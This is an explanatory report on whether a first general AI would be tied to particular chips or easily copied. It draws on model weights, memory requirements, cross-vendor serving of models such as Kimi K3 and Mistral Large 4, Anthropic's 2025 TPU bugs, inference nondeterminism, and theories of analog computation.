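# Would the first general AI depend on special hardware, and could it still be copied?

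## What does it mean to call an AI software?

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that could do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Writers who discuss the consequences of such a system mostly assume that it would be software that its owner could store as a file, copy at little cost and run on any suitable computer. If so, a second general AI could follow within hours of the first, and nobody could destroy the system by destroying one building. If general AI needed a rare chip, or if its knowledge worked only on the single chip that had acquired it, much of this would no longer be true.

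### The parts of a model

Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, calls the model's weights. The weights do nothing without other software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, counts two further components in an AI model: the architecture, which is the plan for combining the numbers, and the inference code, which is the program that carries out the arithmetic on a given input.

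Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for public download in July 2026, shows why the program that runs a model matters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how engineers adapted SGLang, one such program, to an architecture that departs from almost every convention these programs assume. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes similar work on a rival program. Both programs were ready on the day of release, and Moonshot had helped with SGLang. Someone who stole only the weights of an unreleased model would have to reconstruct the architecture and the code without such help.

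A running model also needs memory for a temporary working state. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the model therefore keeps two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every token so far in every layer of the network. Without this collection, called the KV cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text at each step.

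The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the size of this cache in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer), D the length of each list, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. A common design with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each. Its cache takes up 320 kibibytes per token, or about 40 gibibytes for a single request of 128,000 tokens. The cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. *PackKV* (2025) cites a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 gigabytes of weights and a cache of 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens.

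To run, a model needs its weights, a program that fits its architecture, a chip that can execute the program, and enough fast memory near the chip to hold the weights and working state.

### Three acts called copying

People who speak of copying an AI may mean any of three things, and their costs differ greatly. They may mean duplicating the stored file, starting another instance (one more running copy, with the hardware it occupies), or passing on to other instances what one instance has learned in use.

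K3 is a convenient example because it is both strong and public. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it close to the frontier at its release. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, so the model fits on a two-terabyte consumer drive. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours. Each additional copy costs the price of another drive, or nothing if an existing drive has room.

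Starting an instance, however, takes many specialised chips. The same article says the file will not run on a MacBook, and reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the programmable chips that data centres use for neural networks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces that recommendation to Moonshot's own blog and model card. Fewer chips can work. Lambda, a cloud company, served one instance on 16 graphics chips. Hyperstack, another cloud company, used 32 of an older type, at $64 an hour on a "spot" tariff, which is cheaper but does not guarantee uninterrupted service. These figures come from sellers, but they indicate the scale. At Hyperstack's price, one instance costs about $560,000 a year, and a second costs the same again.

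One instance can handle many conversations at once. The serving program processes requests in parallel on the same chips, keeping a separate working state for each, so a conversation costs far less to run than an instance. Anyone who counts "copies" of an AI therefore has to say whether they mean instances or conversations.

Ordinary use does not change the weights of today's models, so whatever K3 learns in a long exchange is held only in the text and the working state. A user can give the text to a second instance, which then reprocesses it, or an engineer can transfer the working state directly if the second instance has the same weights. Both take few resources, but neither changes the model, and a new conversation starts without what K3 learned. To make the learning permanent, a developer has to train the weights further and distribute a new file. Passing on learning would be harder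 with an AI that kept adjusting its own weights as it worked, because two instances with different experience would soon have different weights, and copying one instance's file would lose what the other had learned.

### What AI is supposed to inherit from software

The claim that digital minds would benefit from being copyable predates current models. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) drew on earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1994 about "uploads" (human minds transferred to computers), and by Carl Shulman, who in 2010 considered how such minds might coordinate if someone could copy, delete and restore them. Sotala observed that a human child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while copying a digital mind has "no cost other than access to the hardware required to run it". Nick Bostrom made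 the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that software allows arbitrarily many faithful copies "to fill the available hardware base", in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

Both statements come with a significant condition about hardware. Running an instance of K3 for a year at Hyperstack's price costs more than twice the $216,000 to $252,000 that Sotala gave as the cost of raising an American child to eighteen, though the instance can work on many requests at once.

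Of the properties an AI inherits from being software, exact copying is the most certain. A model's weights are digits, and copying the file reproduces every one of them. Two copies may still answer the same question differently, because serving programs usually pick tokens with some randomness. Exact copying also makes backups possible. In an example from Shulman, reported by Sotala, an upload's owner saves a snapshot while the upload is rested and motivated, then deletes the tired version and restores the snapshot. Models can also be sent to other people, so a developer cannot take back what it has released. NTIA points to the French company Mistral AI, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

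Resuming a paused instance in the same place requires its weights and either its saved working state or the text from which to rebuild that state. Engineers already move this state around for efficiency. *Harvest* (2026) describes a system that moves parts of the cache from a busy chip to the computer's main memory or a neighbouring chip, and notes that recomputing the cache is sometimes quicker than fetching it. K3 overwrites part of its working state as it runs, as LMSYS explains, so anyone who wants to return to an earlier point must either have saved that part in time or run the text again.

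Developers routinely edit a model's weights by training it further. Moonshot did this to K3 to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters and scores 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Outsiders can do the same when the weights are public, and NTIA warns that some will do so to remove safeguards.

Merging is the least certain item, because being digital guarantees that the numbers can be transferred but not that two sets of them will combine into something useful. NTIA lists merging several models among the known ways to customise released weights. Bostrom went much further and imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knew what any of them had learned in the past hour. He added that this needs a standard format for what the copies know, which the first emulations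 of human brains would lack. Sotala's version, in which minds exchange modules of skill, likewise works only to the extent that skills can be separated into modules.

### Where software ends and the chip begins

All of these properties require a boundary between program and chip. In ordinary processors, that boundary is the instruction set, the list of operations the chip can perform. Every program is ultimately translated into these operations. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024), a philosophical paper on machine consciousness, defines a computation as separable from its hardware if it consists entirely of a combination of reference operations. Any system that runs such a computation must be able to perform those operations. A program means the same thing on two chips that share an instruction set, even if the chips differ in size, speed and internal design. If the instruction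 sets differ, a compiler can translate the program, though sometimes a good deal of it must also be rewritten by hand.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the boundary between software and hardware is an illusion, because software is only a configuration of hardware and its behaviour depends on whatever interprets it. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which turned out to be optimal only relative to the abstract machine that interprets its programs. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the agent acts, then performance depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), and no claim about the performance of f₁ alone is objective.

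Bennett's argument seems right, but it is a weaker objection to copying than one might expect. If a million chips supply the same f₂, the file behaves the same way on all of them. The argument does rule out a file whose behaviour doesn't depend on what interprets it, so the practical question is how many suitable interpreters exist and who can make more.

The answer depends on the kind of chip. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop or server, can run any program but does relatively little arithmetic at once. Accelerators do far more in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip designed for one narrow kind of computation. The TPU began as an ASIC, but this report counts it as an accelerator because customers can rent it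 and program it for many different neural networks.

Neuromorphic chips imitate features of nervous systems, for instance by communicating in brief spikes or by placing memory where the computing happens. Whether a chip is neuromorphic does not determine whether its contents can be copied. A digital neuromorphic chip stores exact values, which can be copied unchanged to another chip of the same design. Analog chips represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage or conductance, and two chips from one production line differ slightly, which engineers call device variation. A network trained on one of them may depend on that chip's particular flaws.

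### Five degrees of dependence

An AI is type-bound if it can run at reasonable cost on any chip of a particular type, but not on other types. It is device-bound if it depends on the quirks of one individual chip, so that its stored values do not work properly on another. "Hardware-bound" covers both, and arguments that use the term loosely tend to go wrong, because a shortage of chips only limits how many copies can run, whereas copying a device-bound AI's file does not copy the AI. The table makes finer distinctions.

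| Degree of dependence | Binding | What a copier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on almost any computer | None | The file, the program and an ordinary computer with enough memory |
| Needs accelerators | Type-bound, loosely | The file, a program adapted to the accelerators, and enough of them to buy or rent |
| Needs one custom design | Type-bound | The file, its program, and chips of that design, or else the design and a factory able to make it |
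| Has its weights fixed at manufacture | Type-bound | Another chip from the same production, or the design files and a factory |
| Has learned the quirks of one device | Device-bound | A new round of training for each new device; the stored values are not enough |

Small public models sit in the top row. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists one with 8 billion parameters whose weights take up 16.6 gibibytes, small enough for a well-equipped laptop. K3 belongs in the row below. It depends on a broad class of chip, not on one maker's. Cloud companies usually choose Nvidia chips, but in *This might be the cheapest GPU type for Kimi K3*, ghostplant, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted instructions for running the same file on eight AMD chips.

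Owners can also move a model up the table, to a wider choice of computers, by storing each number less precisely. In the 2026 measurements, a model with 27 billion parameters shrinks from 51.8 to 28.8 gibibytes when each number takes 8 bits instead of 16, though the smaller file only approximates the original.

When a manufacturer builds a model's weights into a chip's circuitry, every chip it makes is a copy of the model, but nobody can make another with just a file and a rented server. Even the factory could not copy a device-bound system by making another chip. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a learning method suited to analog and neuromorphic chips, connects such systems with what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which the knowledge disappears when the hardware fails. Anyone trying to copy such a system would have to start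 from the training method. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that training methods are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights can be kept on a few guarded servers. The training method for a device-bound AI might therefore leak even though the trained system could not.

"Needs" in the table mostly means "needs in order to be useful". K3 can run from a server's ordinary memory, but slowly. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up about 52 gigabytes in compressed form. Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally* calculates that memory delivering 576 gigabytes a second would allow at most eleven tokens a second in theory. The speed in practice is well below that, which the company considers tolerable for overnight jobs but hopeless for an agent that has to act.

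The same reasoning applies to custom digital chips. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can reproduce their arithmetic step by step, and can do so for a hard-wired model too if someone has the weights in readable form. It may still be too slow to be practical, since at a thousandth of the speed, a 43-minute task takes a month. But the slowdown shrinks as ordinary chips improve or engineers find a better program, and a government or company in a hurry may accept it. A faster chip doesn't fix a copy of a device-bound system, which will still give wrong answers unless someone has also measured the original device's quirks and found a way to reproduce them.

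## How far do today's strongest models depend on particular chips?

Researchers dispute whether any present system counts as general AI. If one does, we already know what hardware the first general AI needs, because we know what that system runs on. If none does, the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are the best guide to what a somewhat stronger successor would need. Those whose hardware is publicly known are, like Kimi K3, only loosely type-bound, meaning they can use accelerators from several makers.

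### The chips behind current models

Developers can train a model on one kind of chip and serve it, meaning run the finished model for users, on another. Anthropic, an American AI company, serves its Claude models on three families of chips: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Claude models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more. Each family needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims for answers of the same quality on all three.

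Mistral AI's model Large 4 soon ran on chips very different from those it was trained on. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026. Less than four weeks later, the guide for the serving program vLLM covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). By then the model also ran on an Apple desktop computer, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

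Meta optimised Muse Spark Open, an 800-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, for the chips in Apple's Mac Studio desktop computer, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

### How many chips hold a trillion parameters

These models are fairly undemanding about who made the chip, but they all need a great deal of fast memory. The smallest number of chips that can hold a model is

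n = ⌈(P × b/8 + C) / M⌉

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bits that store each one, C the memory in bytes for the working state, and M the memory of one chip in bytes. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Mistral (2026) reports that Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic a token takes, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes, which is close to the published file's size of 1.06 terabytes.

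Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the 1,060 gigabytes of weights with 68 gigabytes to spare. In practice, less is free. Digital Matters cites vLLM's figure of about 137 gigabytes of weights per chip, slightly more than an eighth of the file, which leaves each chip less than 4 gigabytes for everything else. A single long request to a much smaller model can need ten times that for its KV cache, so vLLM's guide uses sixteen H200s.

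The table shows the result of the same division for other chips, with C set to zero, next to the set-ups in vLLM's guide. The memory sizes and set-ups come from Digital Matters, which took them from the chipmakers' specifications and the guide.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the 8-bit weights (1,060 GB) | Chips to hold the 4-bit weights (610 GB) | Set-up in vLLM's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
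| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 5 | 16 chips, 8-bit |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 4 | 8 chips, 4-bit |
| Nvidia B300 | about 262 GB | 5 | 3 | 8 chips, 8-bit |
| AMD MI350X | 288 GB | 4 | 3 | 8 chips, 8-bit |

At half a byte per parameter, the 4-bit file would be only 525 gigabytes. It is larger partly because Mistral compressed only the experts to 4 bits and kept the other layers at 8. The company reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. According to Lautier, Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run this version. Four is the minimum number of B200s in the table.

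According to Spider's Web, a gaming computer usually has 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory and about 12 more on its graphics card. The 8-bit weights are 33 times too large for 32 gigabytes. Volunteers and small companies have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, at roughly one bit per parameter, but that is still seven times too large. Lautier points out that nobody has published measurements of how such compression affects the answers.

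Some expensive desktop machines can hold these models. A Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web. It must have used one of the more heavily compressed versions, since Mistral's own 4-bit file would not fit. Four Mac Studios with 256 gigabytes each can hold Meta's model. The four cost about $38,000, which most households couldn't afford but a small company easily could. Digital Matters estimates that renting data-centre chips for Large 4 costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, though these would serve far more users at once.

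### Moving a model to another supplier

Running a model requires enough memory of the right kind, but engineers also have to supply kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on one kind of chip. Nvidia's software for this purpose, CUDA, has been the usual choice for years, and models may depend on it more than their developers admit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this dependence in April 2026 with a preview of its V4 model. Until then, Chinese developers had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia's CUDA software, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on a government website in DeepSeek's home city. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company verified its scheme for "expert parallelism" on both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Each chip holds some of the model's experts, and the program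 sends every token to the chips with the experts required to process it, then gathers the results. This produces heavy traffic between chips, and makers connect their chips in different ways, so a change of supplier could easily have caused problems.

Huawei has a counterpart to CUDA called CANN. The South China Morning Post reported that on the day of V4's release, Huawei's engineers described how they had adapted CANN for the model, and the company said its whole Ascend SuperNode line was "fully adapted" to running it. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names three other Chinese chip makers that had V4 working the same day: Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. Huawei had a head start, because DeepSeek had reportedly given it a prerelease version several weeks earlier.

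"Adapted" is also the chip makers' own word, and it doesn't specify how fast or how accurately the model runs. SemiAnalysis had more trouble when it tried V4 on other chips. AMD's software did not work well in the first days, though AMD's engineers improved its performance massively within a month. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well either, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of its code. Moving a large model to another supplier's chips therefore seems to take some weeks of skilled work, and staying with Nvidia, the dominant supplier, can sometimes require such work too.

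It is less clear whether DeepSeek changed suppliers for training. DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, but an unnamed senior Trump administration official said it had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips (Fortune, 2026). These statements could both be true, since a developer can use different chips at different stages. If DeepSeek did use Nvidia's chips, then V4, like Large 4, no longer depends on the hardware it was trained on.

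### What went wrong with Claude in 2025

Getting a model to run on a second kind of chip is easier than getting it to run equally well. Anthropic's postmortem describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025.

One fault was in routing rather than chip design. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the system spread its load. Among customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

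The second fault arose only on Anthropic's TPU servers. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration there, and a feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault shows most clearly how the same weights can behave differently on different chips. To write a token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the likelier ones. On TPUs, several chips share this calculation and must then produce a single ranking. Claude's models calculate the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the relevant part of a TPU works natively with 32 bits, so the TPU's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Some operations then ranked the tokens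 by their 16-bit values and others by their 32-bit values, so they could put different tokens first. Sometimes the most probable token was excluded from the selection.

Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch in precision and took out the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the TPU code used an approximate method that returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

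Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty changes, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and moved some further operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. The problems were in the software around the weights, and none of the fixes involved retraining a model. This is good evidence that Claude's abilities are in weights that all three chip families can use, although it comes from the company's own account. Philipp Schmid, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by InfoQ (2025), called strict equivalence across three platforms "a whole other level" of difficulty compared with serving a model at scale.

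The episode also shows that a faulty copy can go unnoticed. Anthropic took about a month to correct the first fault, even though it had the original developers, working versions on other chips and millions of users. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Someone who moved a stolen model to unfamiliar chips would have fewer ways to check it, and might run a slightly damaged version for a long time without knowing.

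### Why the same weights give different answers

Small differences between chips' results remain even when nothing is broken. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition can therefore affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

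A neural network computes many such sums, often with thousands of terms each. Different chips divide them among their parallel units in different ways, and may use different precision for the intermediate steps. The results usually differ by tiny amounts, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

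This happens on a single chip too, even when the serving program always picks the most probable token. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, examined the cause in September 2025. They found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, hardly matters when a language model is answering requests, because the operations involved seldom depend on that order. According to Berkowitz's summary of their article, most of the operations give the same result every time as long as the size and shape of the batch stay the same.

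However, the number of requests in a batch varies with demand. When that number changes, the chip may split up its sums differently and so round them differently, which means another customer's request can change the answer to yours. Willison (2025) quotes the group as saying that services running on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by rewriting the operations so that their results do not depend on the batch. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the operations were rewritten, and all matched afterwards. Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, puts the overhead of full repeatability at about 34%. Most services presumably have little reason to accept that. The rewriting also makes results repeatable only within one set-up, and a GPU and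 a TPU can still round differently.

A model on a second kind of chip can still be a copy despite such differences. Requiring identical answers would be too strict, because even the same instance can answer differently when its server becomes busy. A better test is whether the answers from two kinds of chip differ in quality, or differ more than two runs on the same chip do. By that test, the versions of Claude on Anthropic's faulty TPU servers were defective copies in late August 2025 and good ones after the repair. An engineer who needed identical answers could get them by making the second computer follow the precision and order of addition of the first, though it might run much more slowly.

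A better objection concerns AI agents that work for days. A single different token early on could lead one instance to try a different approach to its task, and after a week the two instances might have little in common. But this would also happen on identical chips, unless the owner had made their runs fully repeatable. This divergence limits how well anyone can predict one instance by watching another, though both would still start with the same abilities.

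### The hardware lottery

We can't assume that the first general AI will also run on whatever accelerators are for sale, partly because the available hardware affects which research ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her examples from early computer science include ideas that looked like failures and only later succeeded. She expected the problem to get worse, because the more specialised chips become, the more it costs to pursue an idea that does not suit them.

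*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea of a hardware lottery to current AI. Neural networks benefited from the lottery when researchers began to run them on GPUs, and the turning point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Chipmakers now design accelerators for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, so other approaches may lose out. The paper's example is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. It might prove better in the long run, but it lacks hardware that runs it efficiently.

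Researchers have some influence over which chips are available to them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would also help create a market for them. This could weaken the hardware lottery, though it probably wouldn't end it. The paper also observes, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that a field's prevailing approach also shapes which new tools its members develop.

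The hardware lottery partly explains why current models are so portable. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all build accelerators that do this quickly because their customers run such networks, and developers in turn favour models that consist mostly of such multiplication. A method that ran badly on all of these chips could hardly have produced a leading model by 2026, whatever its merits, because training it on a large scale would have cost too much.

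If a quite different method eventually produces general AI, we would expect the leading models of 2026 to be portable whether that method needs a special chip or runs on ordinary accelerators. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other. Here the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the portability of Claude or Large 4 is only weak evidence about what hardware a different method would need.

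It is much stronger evidence about a general AI that comes from improving today's methods, since such a system would mostly use the same operations. The lottery also gives some reason to expect that today's methods, or others that suit the same chips, will produce a general AI first. Researchers test new ideas on the hardware they have, and investors can scale up a promising GPU result on the very large stock of existing chips. A method that needs a new chip might arrive later even if it is better, because its inventor would have to persuade someone to design and manufacture the chip before anyone could know whether the method works on a large scale.

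## Could general intelligence be impossible on ordinary computers?

Some writers claim that no program on an ordinary digital computer could be generally intelligent, however much time and memory it had. This is a stronger claim than saying that a method suits none of today's accelerators, since such a method might still run on them at greater expense. If these writers are right, faster chips would not help, and the first general AI would have to be hardware-bound. Their claim depends only on whether a suitable program could exist, and not on speed or energy, which determine whether running it is affordable.

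### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a control unit with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol just read determine which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one place left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it reaches a halting state, and the tape then holds the answer.

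Other logicians proposed quite different definitions of what someone could calculate by following a fixed procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts that any function computable under one definition turned out to be computable under all the others. The logicians took this as evidence that their definitions captured the informal idea of an algorithm. That claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. An ordinary computer can run any Turing machine's procedure unless it runs out of memory.

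A brain may not be following a procedure, so the Church–Turing thesis doesn't directly apply to it. *Physical Computability Theses* (Copeland and Shagrir) therefore distinguishes that thesis from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what physical systems can compute by any means. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) defends a modest version that covers only physical systems that compute. The bold version, which Piccinini described in a 2006 abstract, *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can compute anything that any physical system can do.

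If the bold version of the thesis is true, some program could use a description of a brain or an analog chip and its inputs to calculate what it does next, to any accuracy we choose. Nobody has proved the thesis. In an online discussion of *The Unexplained Intellect*, a book about computability and the mind, its author agrees that the thesis assumes the laws of nature contain no "oracles", meaning processes that supply answers no Turing machine could calculate. A commenter asks why we should be confident of that when we don't yet know the fundamental laws. This is a fair question, but it gives no reason to expect an oracle in the brain.

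Simulations of chaotic systems lose accuracy because small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles at every step, a simulation has to start with about 1,010 correct binary digits to stay within a thousandth after 1,000 steps. Nobody could measure a brain that finely, so nobody could predict for long what a particular person will do. But a general AI only has to act as some capable person might, which doesn't require predicting any particular person. The person being simulated would also have acted differently if a few molecules had moved another way.

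There is also a simple argument that no human performance is uncomputable in the strict sense. In a lifetime, a person receives a finite amount of input, if we record it to a finite precision, and can respond in only finitely many ways. A finite table could therefore list a response to every possible history of inputs, and a Turing machine could look up each response. Such a table would be far too large to build, and Bennett, who equates intelligence with learning efficiently from few examples, would not count looking things up as intelligent. But anyone who claims that general AI is impossible on ordinary computers must mean that no program of reasonable size would do. For special hardware to be necessary, it would have to be a compact device that no compact program could match.

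### A network with infinitely precise weights

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a device of this kind, at least on paper. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of units whose connections form loops. Each unit updates its value by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

where the x's are the units' current values, the u's are the inputs, and a, b and c are the weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0 and turns anything above 1 into 1.

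According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), the power of such a network depends on the kind of numbers used as its weights. With whole numbers, it can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. With fractions, it can imitate any Turing machine step by step. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits go on forever without following a rule, the network can do things that no Turing machine can.

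The extra power comes from information stored in the digits of a weight. A circuit that answers yes or no to inputs of a given length is finite, so a string of digits can describe it completely. Siegelmann and Sontag took an infinite family of circuits, one for each input length, and wrote their descriptions one after another as the digits of a single number. A network of roughly 1,000 units has this number as a weight. It reads the digits until it reaches the circuit for its input's length, then simulates that circuit.

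The family of circuits can be one that no program could generate. Turing proved, for example, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But there is a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and a network with this number as a weight could read the answer from its digits. For every yes-or-no question about strings of zeros and ones, some network of this kind can answer it, though the time needed may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

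One such weight is enough to let a network do something uncomputable, but only if no program can generate the weight's digits. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) showed in *Computational Power of Neural Networks* that a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain. The square root of 2 has infinitely many digits, but a short program can generate them, so using it as a weight would not let the network do anything uncomputable.

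To set the weight, a builder would have to know the answers already. Siegelmann and Sontag instead had in mind weights that represent physical constants, such as an electrical resistance or the stiffness of a spring, which affect how a system behaves even if nobody can measure them exactly. No builder would then need to know the answers, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a resistance happened to encode the solutions to useful problems. A resistance with patternless digits might let a device produce a sequence that no program generates, but that wouldn't help it to think.

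Learning does not remove the need for a source of uncomputable information. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks whose weights change over time are as powerful as networks with real-number weights, even if each weight is only ever 0 or 1. This is because the mathematical model allows any sequence of changes, including sequences that no program could generate. The uncomputable information then comes from the changes instead of from real-number weights.

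Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, described a chaotic system as powerful as these networks and conjectured that it describes natural phenomena. One possible example was a particle bouncing among mirrors, with the necessary digits built into the shape of the first mirror it hits. She acknowledged that her model assumes a noise-free environment and perfectly continuous matter. She also noted that describing the first q steps requires only q binary digits of precision, and took this as a sign that the model is realistic. But it also means that an ordinary computer given those digits could reproduce those steps.

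Younger, Redd and colleagues (2017), including Siegelmann, later built an optical network and reported that it performs computations that no computer based on the Turing machine can perform. It is hard to see how an experiment could establish this, because every experiment produces a finite list of outputs, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it.

### What noise does to the extra power

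Siegelmann and Sontag showed that for any running time there is an error small enough not to affect the result. But the longer the network runs, the smaller this error has to be, and the noise in a real circuit doesn't shrink over time. Suppose a device stores a weight as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. To use the weight's fiftieth binary digit, it would have to respond to a difference of about a millionth of a billionth of a volt.

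*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, analyses systems in which the noise stays the same size. In their model, noise randomly shifts the system's state after every step, and the system's probability of being right must exceed one half by some fixed margin. They proved that, under a mild condition on the noise, such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can. This holds however small the noise is, even if the system has unlimited time and its weights are arbitrary real numbers.

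Roughly, noise blurs nearby states together, so later steps cannot reliably depend on the differences between them. Because the possible states fill a limited space, only finitely many of them are distinguishable. Digits of a weight that are too fine to survive the blurring do not reliably affect the answer.

A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of ones, but it can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states, so the theorem puts noisy analog devices in the same class as real digital computers. Maass and Orponen also proved that for any task a finite automaton can do on binary strings, some analog network can do it without error if the noise always stays below a certain size.

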